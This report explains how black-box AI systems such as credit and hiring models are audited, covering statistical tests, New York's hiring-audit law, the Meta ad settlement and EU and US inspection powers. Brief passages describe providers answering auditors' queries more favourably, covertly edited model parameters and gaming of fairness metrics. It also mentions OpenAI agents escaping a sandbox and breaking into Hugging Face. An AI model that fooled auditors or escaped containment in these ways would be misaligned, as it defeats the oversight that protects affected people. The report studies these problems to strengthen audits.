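# Auditing Black-Box AI Systems: Legal Powers, Outside Testing and Control Without Full Disclosure

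## What makes an AI system a black box and what an audit must establish

An AI system is a black box when outsiders can see its outputs but not how it produces them, because the owner withholds its inner workings, because people cannot understand them, or both. Lenders use such systems to score loan applications, employers to rank job candidates, and American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The usual way to check them is an audit, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) as an evidence-based examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. An audit assures others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. The auditor of a black box must give that assurance about a system whose inner workings the public, and often the auditor, cannot examine.

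### How a learned model reaches a decision

Suppose an employee of a lender wrote a rule to refuse loans to anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed a fixed share of income. Anyone who obtained the rule could read it and dispute it. A learned model has no such written rule. Its developer collects records of past loans, each with facts about the borrower and whether the borrower repaid, and chooses a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at arbitrary values. A training program runs the records through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from what happened, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds the error stops shrinking, and the developer freezes the parameters.

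In the simplest case the result is a weighted sum:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k + b$$

The $x$'s are the applicant's details written as numbers (income, existing debt, years in the same job), the $w$'s and $b$ are the parameters, and the lender approves the loan if the score $s$ exceeds a cutoff. A person can still interpret this formula. A large negative weight on existing debt, for example, means that debt counts against the applicant. But a neural network stacks many such sums in rows. The results of each row pass through a simple curved function and become the inputs of the next, so a single parameter in the last row multiplies a quantity that has no name and depends on nearly everything in the application. Nobody chose the weights, although people chose the records, the shape of the formula, the measure of error and the cutoff.

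The human choices also do not determine how the model will turn out. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same training data can produce many different models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness depending on the settings and the learning method. Even the same formula trained by the same procedure can end up with different parameters if it starts from different values. An auditor who examines only how a model was built therefore cannot say how it behaves. Cen and Alur conclude that a meaningful audit needs at least the ability to query the trained model.

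### Secrecy and unintelligibility

People outside the company fail to understand such a model for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification, restated in *Data over dialogue* (2025), lists concealment by the owner, the reader's lack of technical training, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. An auditor can make up for missing training by hiring someone who has it, so the remaining obstacles are concealment and the mismatch with human reasoning.

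Secrecy is a choice made by the provider, the company or public body whose system is audited. Providers usually defend it by arguing that rivals would copy the model or that applicants would game it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that both defences are weaker than they sound. Applicants can game a model only if they can easily change a detail that improves their score without becoming a better risk. They cannot change their age, and a borrower who pays off a debt to raise a score has become more creditworthy. Trade secret law ordinarily limits how long a secret lasts by allowing rivals to take a product apart or invent it independently. But a lending model is never sold in a form that rivals could take apart, its decisions are scattered over many applicants, and often only the lender knows how they turned out. The secret may therefore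 last longer than the original investment justifies.

Disclosure ends secrecy but does not make a system easier to understand. If the lender published every parameter, a reader would have a long list of numbers, none of which would explain why a given applicant was refused. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) attributes part of this difficulty to the number of parameters and connections between them, and part to the system forming its own patterns from the data. More staff and time might help with the system's size, but would probably help less with a pattern that matches no concept a loan officer has ever used.

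Cofone and Strandburg accept that some models are inscrutable but argue that providers exaggerate the problem. Providers choose how opaque their models are, and a more readable model often performs nearly as well. Data scientists also have methods for interpreting the outputs of opaque models. Providers can always publish what they trained a model to achieve and which data they used.

Cen and Alur recount an episode at Facebook that supports this last point. Around 2017, one of the objectives behind the News Feed gave an emoji "reaction" five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An outsider who had seen that one line of the objective could have questioned the weighting years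 earlier without understanding any of the model's parameters. Disclosures of this kind expose bad choices by developers, but only testing can show whether the finished model approves one group of people less often than another, since the same objective and data are compatible with many models.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability. A system is auditable if someone independent can assess it systematically against a standard. It is transparent if information about it is available, and explainable if people can follow how it decides. Transparency and explainability make an audit easier, but a system can be auditable even where both are lacking.

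### Who audits, and with what access

The provider has the most information and the most to lose from a bad result. The affected person, here the loan applicant, typically sees a single decision and cannot tell from it whether a pattern exists. A regulator enforces the law on behalf of such people and may examine the system itself or rely on others to do so. In the European Union, for example, member states designate organisations called notified bodies to assess certain high-risk AI systems before they reach the market. The auditor is whoever carries out the examination.

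An internal auditor works for the provider. Internal audits can catch a fault early, and Amazon's own tests showed that a machine-learning tool for screening CVs put women at a disadvantage. Their weakness is that the provider decides what anyone else gets to know. The public heard about Amazon's tool from a Reuters report in 2018. An external auditor comes from outside the provider but may work for it as a paid contractor. An independent auditor is an outsider with no stake in the result.

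Writers on auditing use different labels for auditors paid by the company they audit, so readers of audit reports should check what each label means. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe a convention of first-, second- and third-party audits, and warn that some people call a consultant paid by the company a "third party". *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves that term for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer and classes hired consultancies as second parties. Cen and Alur call the hired firm "external" and count regulators, journalists and non-profits as third parties as long as the audited organisation has not hired them. Raji and colleagues give an example of why payment matters, a consulting company's audit of HireVue, which makes hiring software. HireVue controlled the publication, and conflicting accounts of the findings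 followed.

Auditors also differ in how far into the system they can see. The standard terms come from security and software testing, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, apply them to AI:

- Black-box access is permission to send inputs to the system and see its answers, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, such as the probabilities behind an answer.
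- White-box access opens the model's parameters and internal activity to the auditor.

The phrase "black box" is thus used in two senses. A lender's model can be a black box to the public while an auditor under a duty of confidentiality has white-box access to it. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the parameters to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. How much each level of access reveals, and how much it burdens the provider, is disputed.

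### The lender and the approval gap

For example, suppose a lender uses a secret model to decide on applications, and a hypothetical rule limits the difference in approval rates between two groups of applicants, A and B, to 5 percentage points. The auditor submits the details of 200 applicants from each group to the model and records its decisions. These inputs form the audit set, written $S$ in the formulas below.

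Write $h(x) = 1$ if the model approves applicant $x$ and $h(x) = 0$ if it refuses. With $S_A$ for the group A applicants in the audit set and $n_A$ for their number, the approval rate of group A is

$$p_A = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{x \in S_A} h(x)$$

and the same expression with B in place of A gives $p_B$. The approval gap is the distance between the two rates:

$$\Delta_S = |p_A - p_B|$$

The lender passes if $\Delta_S \le \varepsilon$, where the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. Researchers call $\Delta_S$ the demographic parity gap. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) set up their audits the same way in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, with a gap, an audit set and a threshold.

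The auditor can compute $\Delta_S$ from the system's answers alone, which makes the approval gap a natural first test for a secret system. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) similarly observes that input and output data may be enough for a researcher to investigate whether a system has discriminated unlawfully. Commenters to the agency thought that judging the damage from malign use of an advanced model could require much deeper access.

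The invented rule, however, concerns everyone who applies to the lender, and the auditor has seen only the audit set. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define the gap for the whole population:

$$\Delta = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h(X)\mid A] - \mathbb{E}[h(X)\mid B]\,\big|$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[h(X)\mid A]$ is the average of the model's answers over all applicants from group A, which for yes-or-no answers is that group's true approval rate. $\Delta_S$ estimates $\Delta$, with an error that depends on which applicants were sampled. To report that the lender complies, the auditor has to establish that $\Delta$ is within the limit, that the recorded answers are the ones real customers would have received, and that they came from the model the lender uses.

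### What stands in the auditor's way

Few laws set a criterion as definite as 5 percentage points. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, forbids employers to use automated hiring tools without a yearly bias audit. Cen and Alur found that its rules require enough data for "statistically significant" results but do not explain how to judge significance, or specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that audits can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data when nobody has specified the criterion. Its example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The tool's developer replied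 that the scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups.

Getting access to a system is often harder than deciding what to measure. Every audit scheme that Raji and colleagues surveyed in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care had some way to obtain confidential information. AI has few equivalents. Under the EU's AI Act, according to *Rule of Thumb* (2026), market surveillance authorities can obtain the datasets behind a high-risk system and, in limited circumstances, its source code, but normally cannot feed the model new inputs to see how it responds. Outsiders without official powers depend largely on goodwill. Godinot and colleagues mention research projects that got access to data only after repeated delays, or never got it. Access may remain limited even after a serious incident. When autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems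 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues report that the three could not query the main model involved.

Providers cite trade secrets as a reason for such limits, and legislators have taken this concern into account. The risk assessment section of California's privacy statute, for example, does not require a business to divulge trade secrets. The concern has some basis. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even ordinary query access to infer characteristics of a model, extract some of its training data or train a cheaper imitation. The lender's files also contain personal data about people who never agreed to take part in an audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access but accept that many details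 should remain confidential, so they do not expect public transparency alone to be enough.

Even an auditor with access may find too few usable cases. The New York rules call for historical data and forbid the auditor to infer a candidate's race or sex when it isn't recorded, so a large set of applications may contain only a few usable ones. The auditor may then construct test cases, but the rules give no guidance on how to do so, and different methods can produce very different results. The system's answers may also be false, since a provider that recognises the auditor's questions can treat them more generously than those of its customers.

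Finally, the model may change. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice to the researchers. Such changes need not be made in bad faith, since developers retrain some models every few weeks. That is faster than anyone can complete a full review, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days. The answers the lender's model gives for 200 applicants from each group describe one set of parameters, which retraining on last month's loans replaces. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that an investigator who arrives after harm has occurred needs the provider's cooperation and reliable evidence of which version was running at the time.

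## Turning a legal rule into a measurable test

The invented lending rule came with a formula and a limit, but real statutes seldom do. Most use general words to forbid an outcome such as discrimination. A legislature, an agency or the auditor must then decide which number would show a breach, for which people and above what limit, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

The wording of a legal duty determines whether an auditor can judge compliance from a system's answers. US employment law prohibits disparate impact, which *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes as a discriminatory outcome for which an employer is responsible even if nobody intended it. An auditor can look for disparate impact by counting decisions. Intentional discrimination also depends on what people at the company knew and wanted, and Cen and Alur note that a model's answers cannot reveal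 its developers' intentions.

The auditor then has to choose what to measure, and two reasonable measures can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose the lender approves 10% of applicants from group A and 6% from group B. The gap is 4 percentage points, within the limit of 5, but applicants from B are only 0.6 times as likely to be approved as those from A. If the rates are 90% and 80%, the gap is 10 points and the lender fails, although the ratio is much closer to equality at 0.89. A statute that only requires equal treatment does not specify which comparison to use.

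Cen and Alur write any such requirement as a function $g$ of the model, defined so that the model complies when $g(h) \le 0$. For the lender,

$$g(h) = \Delta - \varepsilon$$

where $\Delta$ is the approval gap among all applicants and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance of 0.05. A limit on the worst harm a system may do fits the same form, with the largest harm over a set of inputs in place of $\Delta$. So does a rule that similar people must receive similar decisions, but there someone must first define how similar two people are.

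The choice of population can also change the result. If the lender's website discourages members of group B from applying, approval rates among applicants won't show it. No statistical method can determine the threshold, because it represents how much inequality the law allows.

### The burden of proof as a hypothesis test

Statisticians handle the sampling error in a measured gap with a hypothesis test. They start from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and abandon it only if the data would be very unlikely were it true. Cen and Alur argue that legal procedure has the same structure. The null hypothesis corresponds to the legal presumption, and the evidence needed to reject it corresponds to the burden of proof. An auditor who presumes that the lender complies tests

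$$H_0: g(h) \le 0 \quad \text{against} \quad H_1: g(h) > 0$$

and reports a breach only if the evidence is strong enough to reject $H_0$. The auditor fixes in advance how often the test may wrongly condemn a compliant lender, commonly 5% of the time, and within that limit looks for the test that catches the most violators. The auditor also needs assumptions about how the evidence arose, for example that the audit set is a random sample of applicants. Without them neither error rate has a definite value.

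Reversing the presumption swaps the two hypotheses. The lender is now presumed to be in breach unless the evidence shows otherwise, and a violator passes at most 5% of the time.

With 200 applicants from each group the swap makes a large difference. If the lender approves about 60% of each group, the standard error of the measured gap, its typical random variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

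or 4.9 points. A test with a 5% error rate needs a margin of about 1.645 standard errors, roughly 8 points. An auditor who presumes compliance can therefore report a breach only when the measured gap exceeds about 13 points, the limit of 5 plus the margin of 8. An auditor who presumes a breach can clear the lender only if the measured gap plus 8 points stays below 5, which is impossible even with a measured gap of zero. For every result between 0 and 13 points, the presumption alone decides the outcome. A larger audit set would shrink that range.

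The presumption also affects what providers are willing to hand over. If the auditor must prove a breach, thin evidence protects the provider. Cen and Alur apply this to New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144. Under a presumption of compliance, employers do best by releasing as little historical data as they can, and the rules do not fix the period the data must cover. Under the reverse presumption, employers gain by supplying more, but a small employer with few applicants could fail however fairly it behaved.

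The city's demand for "statistically significant" data has the same problem. A significant result can justify rejecting a null hypothesis but can never confirm one. If the null hypothesis is that the tool is fair, and it is, an auditor who collects data until the result is significant may never finish or may stop at a false alarm. Repeated tests make false alarms more likely. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if every group fares equally well.

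### The impact ratio in New York's hiring law

Local Law 144 goes further than most statutes in naming a quantity. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ* gives 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement. An independent auditor must calculate how often the tool selects candidates of each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, and then divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group:

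$$\text{impact ratio of group } i = \frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}$$

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.8 for women.

Under the "four-fifths rule", the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The commission calls this a rule of thumb, and it is not the legal standard for discrimination. Local Law 144 does not adopt this or any other threshold. As Groves and colleagues explain, an employer whose tool produces a very low ratio has no duty under this law to repair the tool or stop using it. The employer only has to publish the audit. Other anti-discrimination law still applies, and a different city agency enforces it.

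When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, object that this measure ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1, but men hold all the scores in the top tenth. An employer who interviews only the top tenth would invite no women. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, but their objection is still valid. Gerchick and colleagues raise it as well, since employers set their own cutoffs and rarely use the median.

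The law leaves each employer to judge whether it needs an audit. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and the city's rules narrow this to tools whose output is the main reason for a decision. Two employers with the same software can therefore reach different conclusions, and job applicants have no formal way to challenge either. Groves and colleagues attribute the narrow wording to industry lobbying. Civil society groups had warned during the public consultation that this wording would let employers declare themselves exempt.

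Employers that do commission an audit may rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, and the audit may leave out the ratios for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

### Compliance and the quality of the audits

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024, after sending 42 invitations. They also searched for published audits and found 19 in a city with many thousands of employers. Five of these came from software vendors, which the law does not require to publish anything. Because employers decide whether they are covered, a missing audit does not prove a violation, a situation that *Null Compliance* (2024) calls "null compliance". The employer may use no such tool, may have judged its tool exempt, or may be breaking the law, and nobody outside can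 tell which.

The interviews suggest treating even the published ratios with caution. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of a client's data that gave excellent results, because the city's guidance barely covers sampling. Several described trouble getting data from vendors, who were not the auditors' clients and had no duty to cooperate. Some auditors guessed candidates' race or sex from names, which the rules forbid. One client had no records of candidates' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female.

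Over more than a year, Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024 and entered the results in a common dataset. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although by an industry estimate more than 98% of them use applicant-tracking software. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, despite the yearly requirement.

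Among the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had earlier found 96% of 386 ratios above that level. The two figures are compatible because each audit reports many ratios and counts towards the 53% if even one is low. All of the low ratios came from comparisons of racial groups or combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men and women alone.

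It is less certain how well these ratios describe real hiring. Three quarters of the reports clearly used historical data, 16% used test data, and 9% had an unclear source. One auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate, so these numbers provide no information about the tools being audited.

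Missing records are more common still. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If $a$ members of a group applied, $s$ of them advanced, and a further $x$ applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate $r$ lies within

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \le r \le \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

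provided that all the missing applicants might belong to that group. Suppose 50 further people had applied in the example above without stating their sex. The selection rate for women could be anything from 40/150 to 90/150, and dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. Applied to the published audits, this method puts the lower bound under 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. That is a worst case, and Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same make-up as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

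The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review that found the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. These figures do not give a violation rate for the city's employers, because the violations are only potential and one company may account for several. They do show that two public bodies can apply the same law and reach very different results.

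A newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble spotting breaches where employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An inspector who mainly checks published audits will miss those employers. The review made 13 recommendations, and the department has promised to adopt most of them, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, which also conducts bias audits.

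### Numerical targets in the Meta settlement

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, under the Fair Housing Act, alleging discrimination in housing advertisements. The department said Meta's software chose which users saw a housing ad partly by characteristics such as sex and race, so the people who saw the ad differed from those the advertiser had made eligible. The parties settled within days. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a system to reduce the differences between the two audiences. The court made no finding on whether Meta had broken the law.

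The settlement's measure is called variance, though it is not the variance of statistics textbooks. For each ad, let $e_i$ be group $i$'s share of the eligible audience, weighted by how many ads of any kind its members saw in the previous 30 days, and let $d_i$ be the group's share of the times this ad appeared, known as impressions. Then

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |e_i - d_i|$$

If the eligible audience is half men and half women but men receive 40% of the impressions, $V$ is 0.1, the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men for the audiences to match. Meta's Variance Reduction System measures $V$ as an ad runs and adjusts the advertiser's bids to reach more of the under-served group or less of the over-served one.

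In January 2023 the parties agreed on the share of housing ads that had to stay within each limit. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the targets:

| Variance limit | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
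| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Race is "estimated" because Meta infers it from surnames and postal codes. New York forbids such inference, so its audits leave out many applicants whose race is unknown. The settlement keeps such people in the count, but errors in the estimates carry over into the variance.

An outside consulting firm, Guidehouse, was responsible for verifying the results. Meta proposed and paid the firm with the department's consent, which bears on the firm's independence. Every four months, Meta reported the eligible and actual impressions by group for each ad with at least 300 impressions, along with its own calculation of the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the variance for each ad and used synthetic data to test how sensitive the results were to the noise Meta added for privacy and to Meta's method of estimating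 race.

Imana and colleagues stress that this can establish little. The reviewer ran no test ads and had no direct access to Meta's internal data, so it could check Meta's arithmetic far better than the impression counts behind it. On paper its position was stronger, since the department's announcement says that Meta had to provide any information necessary to verify compliance and that the court would resolve disputes over what that included.

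The Justice Department's page on the case lists five verification reports from June 2023 to October 2024, the last updated that December. The parties' letter to the court set the settlement's end date as 27 June 2026, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* showed no earlier termination as of November 2025.

A New York employer can publish a bad ratio and continue as before, whereas Meta would have breached a court-approved agreement if it had missed a target during those four years. Unlike those employers, Meta also could not decide for itself whether its system was covered. But the department won these terms in a lawsuit against one company, over one kind of decision that the company logs in enormous numbers, and few duties offer such favourable conditions.

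### Duties without an agreed measure

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Each step that worked for housing ads fails here. There is no accepted unit for damage to public debate, and no agreed way to weigh it against other harms, such as harm to children's health. The platform affects a whole society, and there is no similar society without the platform to compare it with. The Act sets no numerical limit and requires measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

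The outcome is also weak evidence of how well the company behaved. A platform may take every sensible precaution and still see a false rumour spread before an election, because politicians, newspapers and rival platforms spread it too, and a platform that does nothing may avoid the problem by luck. A duty to manage a risk concerns the company's conduct, and most of the evidence of that conduct is in its records.

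The Act therefore requires the platform to assess its own risks and an independent auditor to check each year whether it has met its obligations. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that laws often leave vague what it means to audit an AI system, and includes these audits for "compliance" among its examples. In practice, the auditor can check whether the assessment exists, whether the company completed it before launching a risky feature, whether it covers the risks named in the law, and whether the promised measures were carried out. Other laws rely on similar documents. Cen and Alur describe a Canadian directive that requires federal bodies to complete a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation before using an automated decision system.

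When a statute doesn't specify a quantity, population and threshold to test, an auditor may be able to take them from a company's own commitments. If a platform promises to review reported election posts within 24 hours, the auditor can sample the reports and calculate how many were reviewed in time. But the company may have chosen a promise that is easy to keep.

An audit can also combine tests of outcomes with checks of conduct. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes written criteria for New York's bias audits in three parts: the impact ratios, the organisation's governance and its risk assessment. An auditor using these criteria would examine whether any ratio is low and who in the company is responsible for it.

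A poor metric can be worse than none, because companies adjust their behaviour to it and the public takes a good figure as proof. Regulators should therefore be wary of attaching even a rough number to every duty, although the alternative, paperwork, is easy to produce. Gerchick and colleagues found a dashboard that marked every result for a hiring tool green on the basis of test data alone. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' demographic data were missing, and had published no audit in which a tool failed. Such results can mislead applicants, who would know without an audit that nobody had vouched for the tool.

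Meta's variance targets are more carefully designed, but Imana and colleagues still show several ways to meet them without helping anyone find a home. The formula counts impressions, so showing the same ad repeatedly to the same few women improves the figure as much as reaching new ones. A company could also meet the target by levelling down. Suppose men see an ad 6,000 times and women 4,000 times, when the eligible audience is evenly split. Withholding 2,000 impressions from men cuts the variance from 0.1 to zero without showing women anything new. Every ad counts equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million, so a company could meet the target with small advertisers and leave its largest ones alone.

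The existence of these loopholes in the terms does not show that Meta used them. To test the system in practice, Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical ads, with and without variance reduction, using only the tools open to any advertiser. The target did lead to lower variance, but the adjusted ads reached fewer different people and cost more per person reached, so fewer people saw the housing on offer for the same budget. Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method that splits the advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The loss of reach therefore came from the way Meta chose to meet the target, and a reviewer who received no cost data could not have noticed it.

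## Obtaining the right to inspect

Guidehouse could review Meta's figures because a court-approved settlement provided for the review. Anyone who wants to examine the lender's model needs a similar basis, which can come from a statute, a court order, a contract or the provider's own promise. Someone without one can still test the system from outside, at some legal risk. The routes differ in who may inspect, what they may see, what the provider may withhold and what happens if it refuses.

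### Powers of authorities under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes credit-scoring models as high-risk, along with systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement. National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of ordinary products, supervise most of these systems. Article 74 obliges providers to give these authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test a system. An authority can obtain the source code only if it gives reasons for its request, needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has already exhausted the checks it can make from documents and data or found them insufficient.

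An authority that inspects only documents and data may miss a doctored model. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) took models trained on four datasets about credit, income and reoffending. They edited the parameters by hand to reverse the decision for one chosen person while leaving other people's decisions unchanged. They succeeded for all but one of the people in their validation data, and the model's error stayed within 1% of the original's. A provider can describe such an edit vaguely in its paperwork, and queries do not expose it, but an auditor who has the code as well as the data can find it. Even that check would miss a provider that trains many plausible models and keeps the most convenient one, unless the provider had registered beforehand how it would choose a model.

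The Act gives authorities less help in testing a system. General EU product rules let them inspect premises unannounced and buy products under a false identity to take them apart. They could buy hiring software that is on open sale, but not a bank's in-house scoring model. Under Article 77, a public body that protects fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test if the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination occurred. Notified bodies, which certify some systems before sale, can demand the trained model, including its parameters, as a last resort. Most credit and hiring systems never reach a notified body, because the Act lets their providers do the assessment themselves.

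These powers have little use for now because most of the Act's high-risk duties have been postponed. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before those duties were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, the high-risk requirements do not apply to European lenders, although data protection and discrimination law already do.

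The amendment did not delay enforcement against providers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Their duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has had full powers to investigate them since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The office can demand documents under Article 91. If those are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

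The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A scoring tool that a lender builds on another company's model falls outside that rule.

Providers cannot cite trade secrets to refuse any of these authorities access. Under Article 78, officials may request only the data they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must protect trade secrets and source code. An official who learns how the lender's model works therefore cannot simply tell the applicants.

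### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give three groups of outsiders access. The first group is auditors, whom the platform chooses and pays to audit it every year. Under Article 37, the platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous year, may not audit it for more than ten consecutive years, and may not charge a fee that depends on the result. The platform may remove confidential passages from the published report, but the Commission receives the complete version with reasons for each removal.

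The second group is researchers. A national regulator can approve researchers who have a university or similar affiliation, no commercial interest and a project on the risks named in the Act, and can then require the platform to give them internal data. The platform has 15 days to object, and can do so only because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative. Researchers have been able to use this procedure since 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Qualifying researchers can also ask the platform directly for data that is already public on it.

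The Commission has the strongest powers. Its inspectors can enter a company's offices and require explanations of its algorithms, and they may bring outside experts. A company that refuses an inspection or gives false information risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover. The maximum rises to 6% for breaching the Act's main duties, and the Commission can also impose daily penalties until the company complies.

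In January 2025 the Commission used some of these powers on the social network X. It asked for internal documents on X's recommendation system and for access to some of its commercial programming interfaces, so that officials could look at content moderation and the spread of posts directly. That December it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. One of the three grounds was that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. In October the Commission had reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok on the same duty. The fine shows that shutting researchers out can cost a platform money, but the Commission took almost two years from opening the case to impose it, which is too long for a researcher who wants to study an election.

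### American laws on frontier models

The United States has no general statute like Article 74. The newest state laws cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and the first of them, California's SB 53, gives outsiders information but no right to enter. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the maximum penalty is $1 million. *SB 53* also requires an internal channel through which employees can report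 dangers anonymously.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly third-party audits. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and that its author left the audits out of SB 53. The omission mattered in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A state official told a hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. California therefore could not demand a report, and it had no auditor already inside the company.

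New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that the Illinois law sets rules for the auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results.

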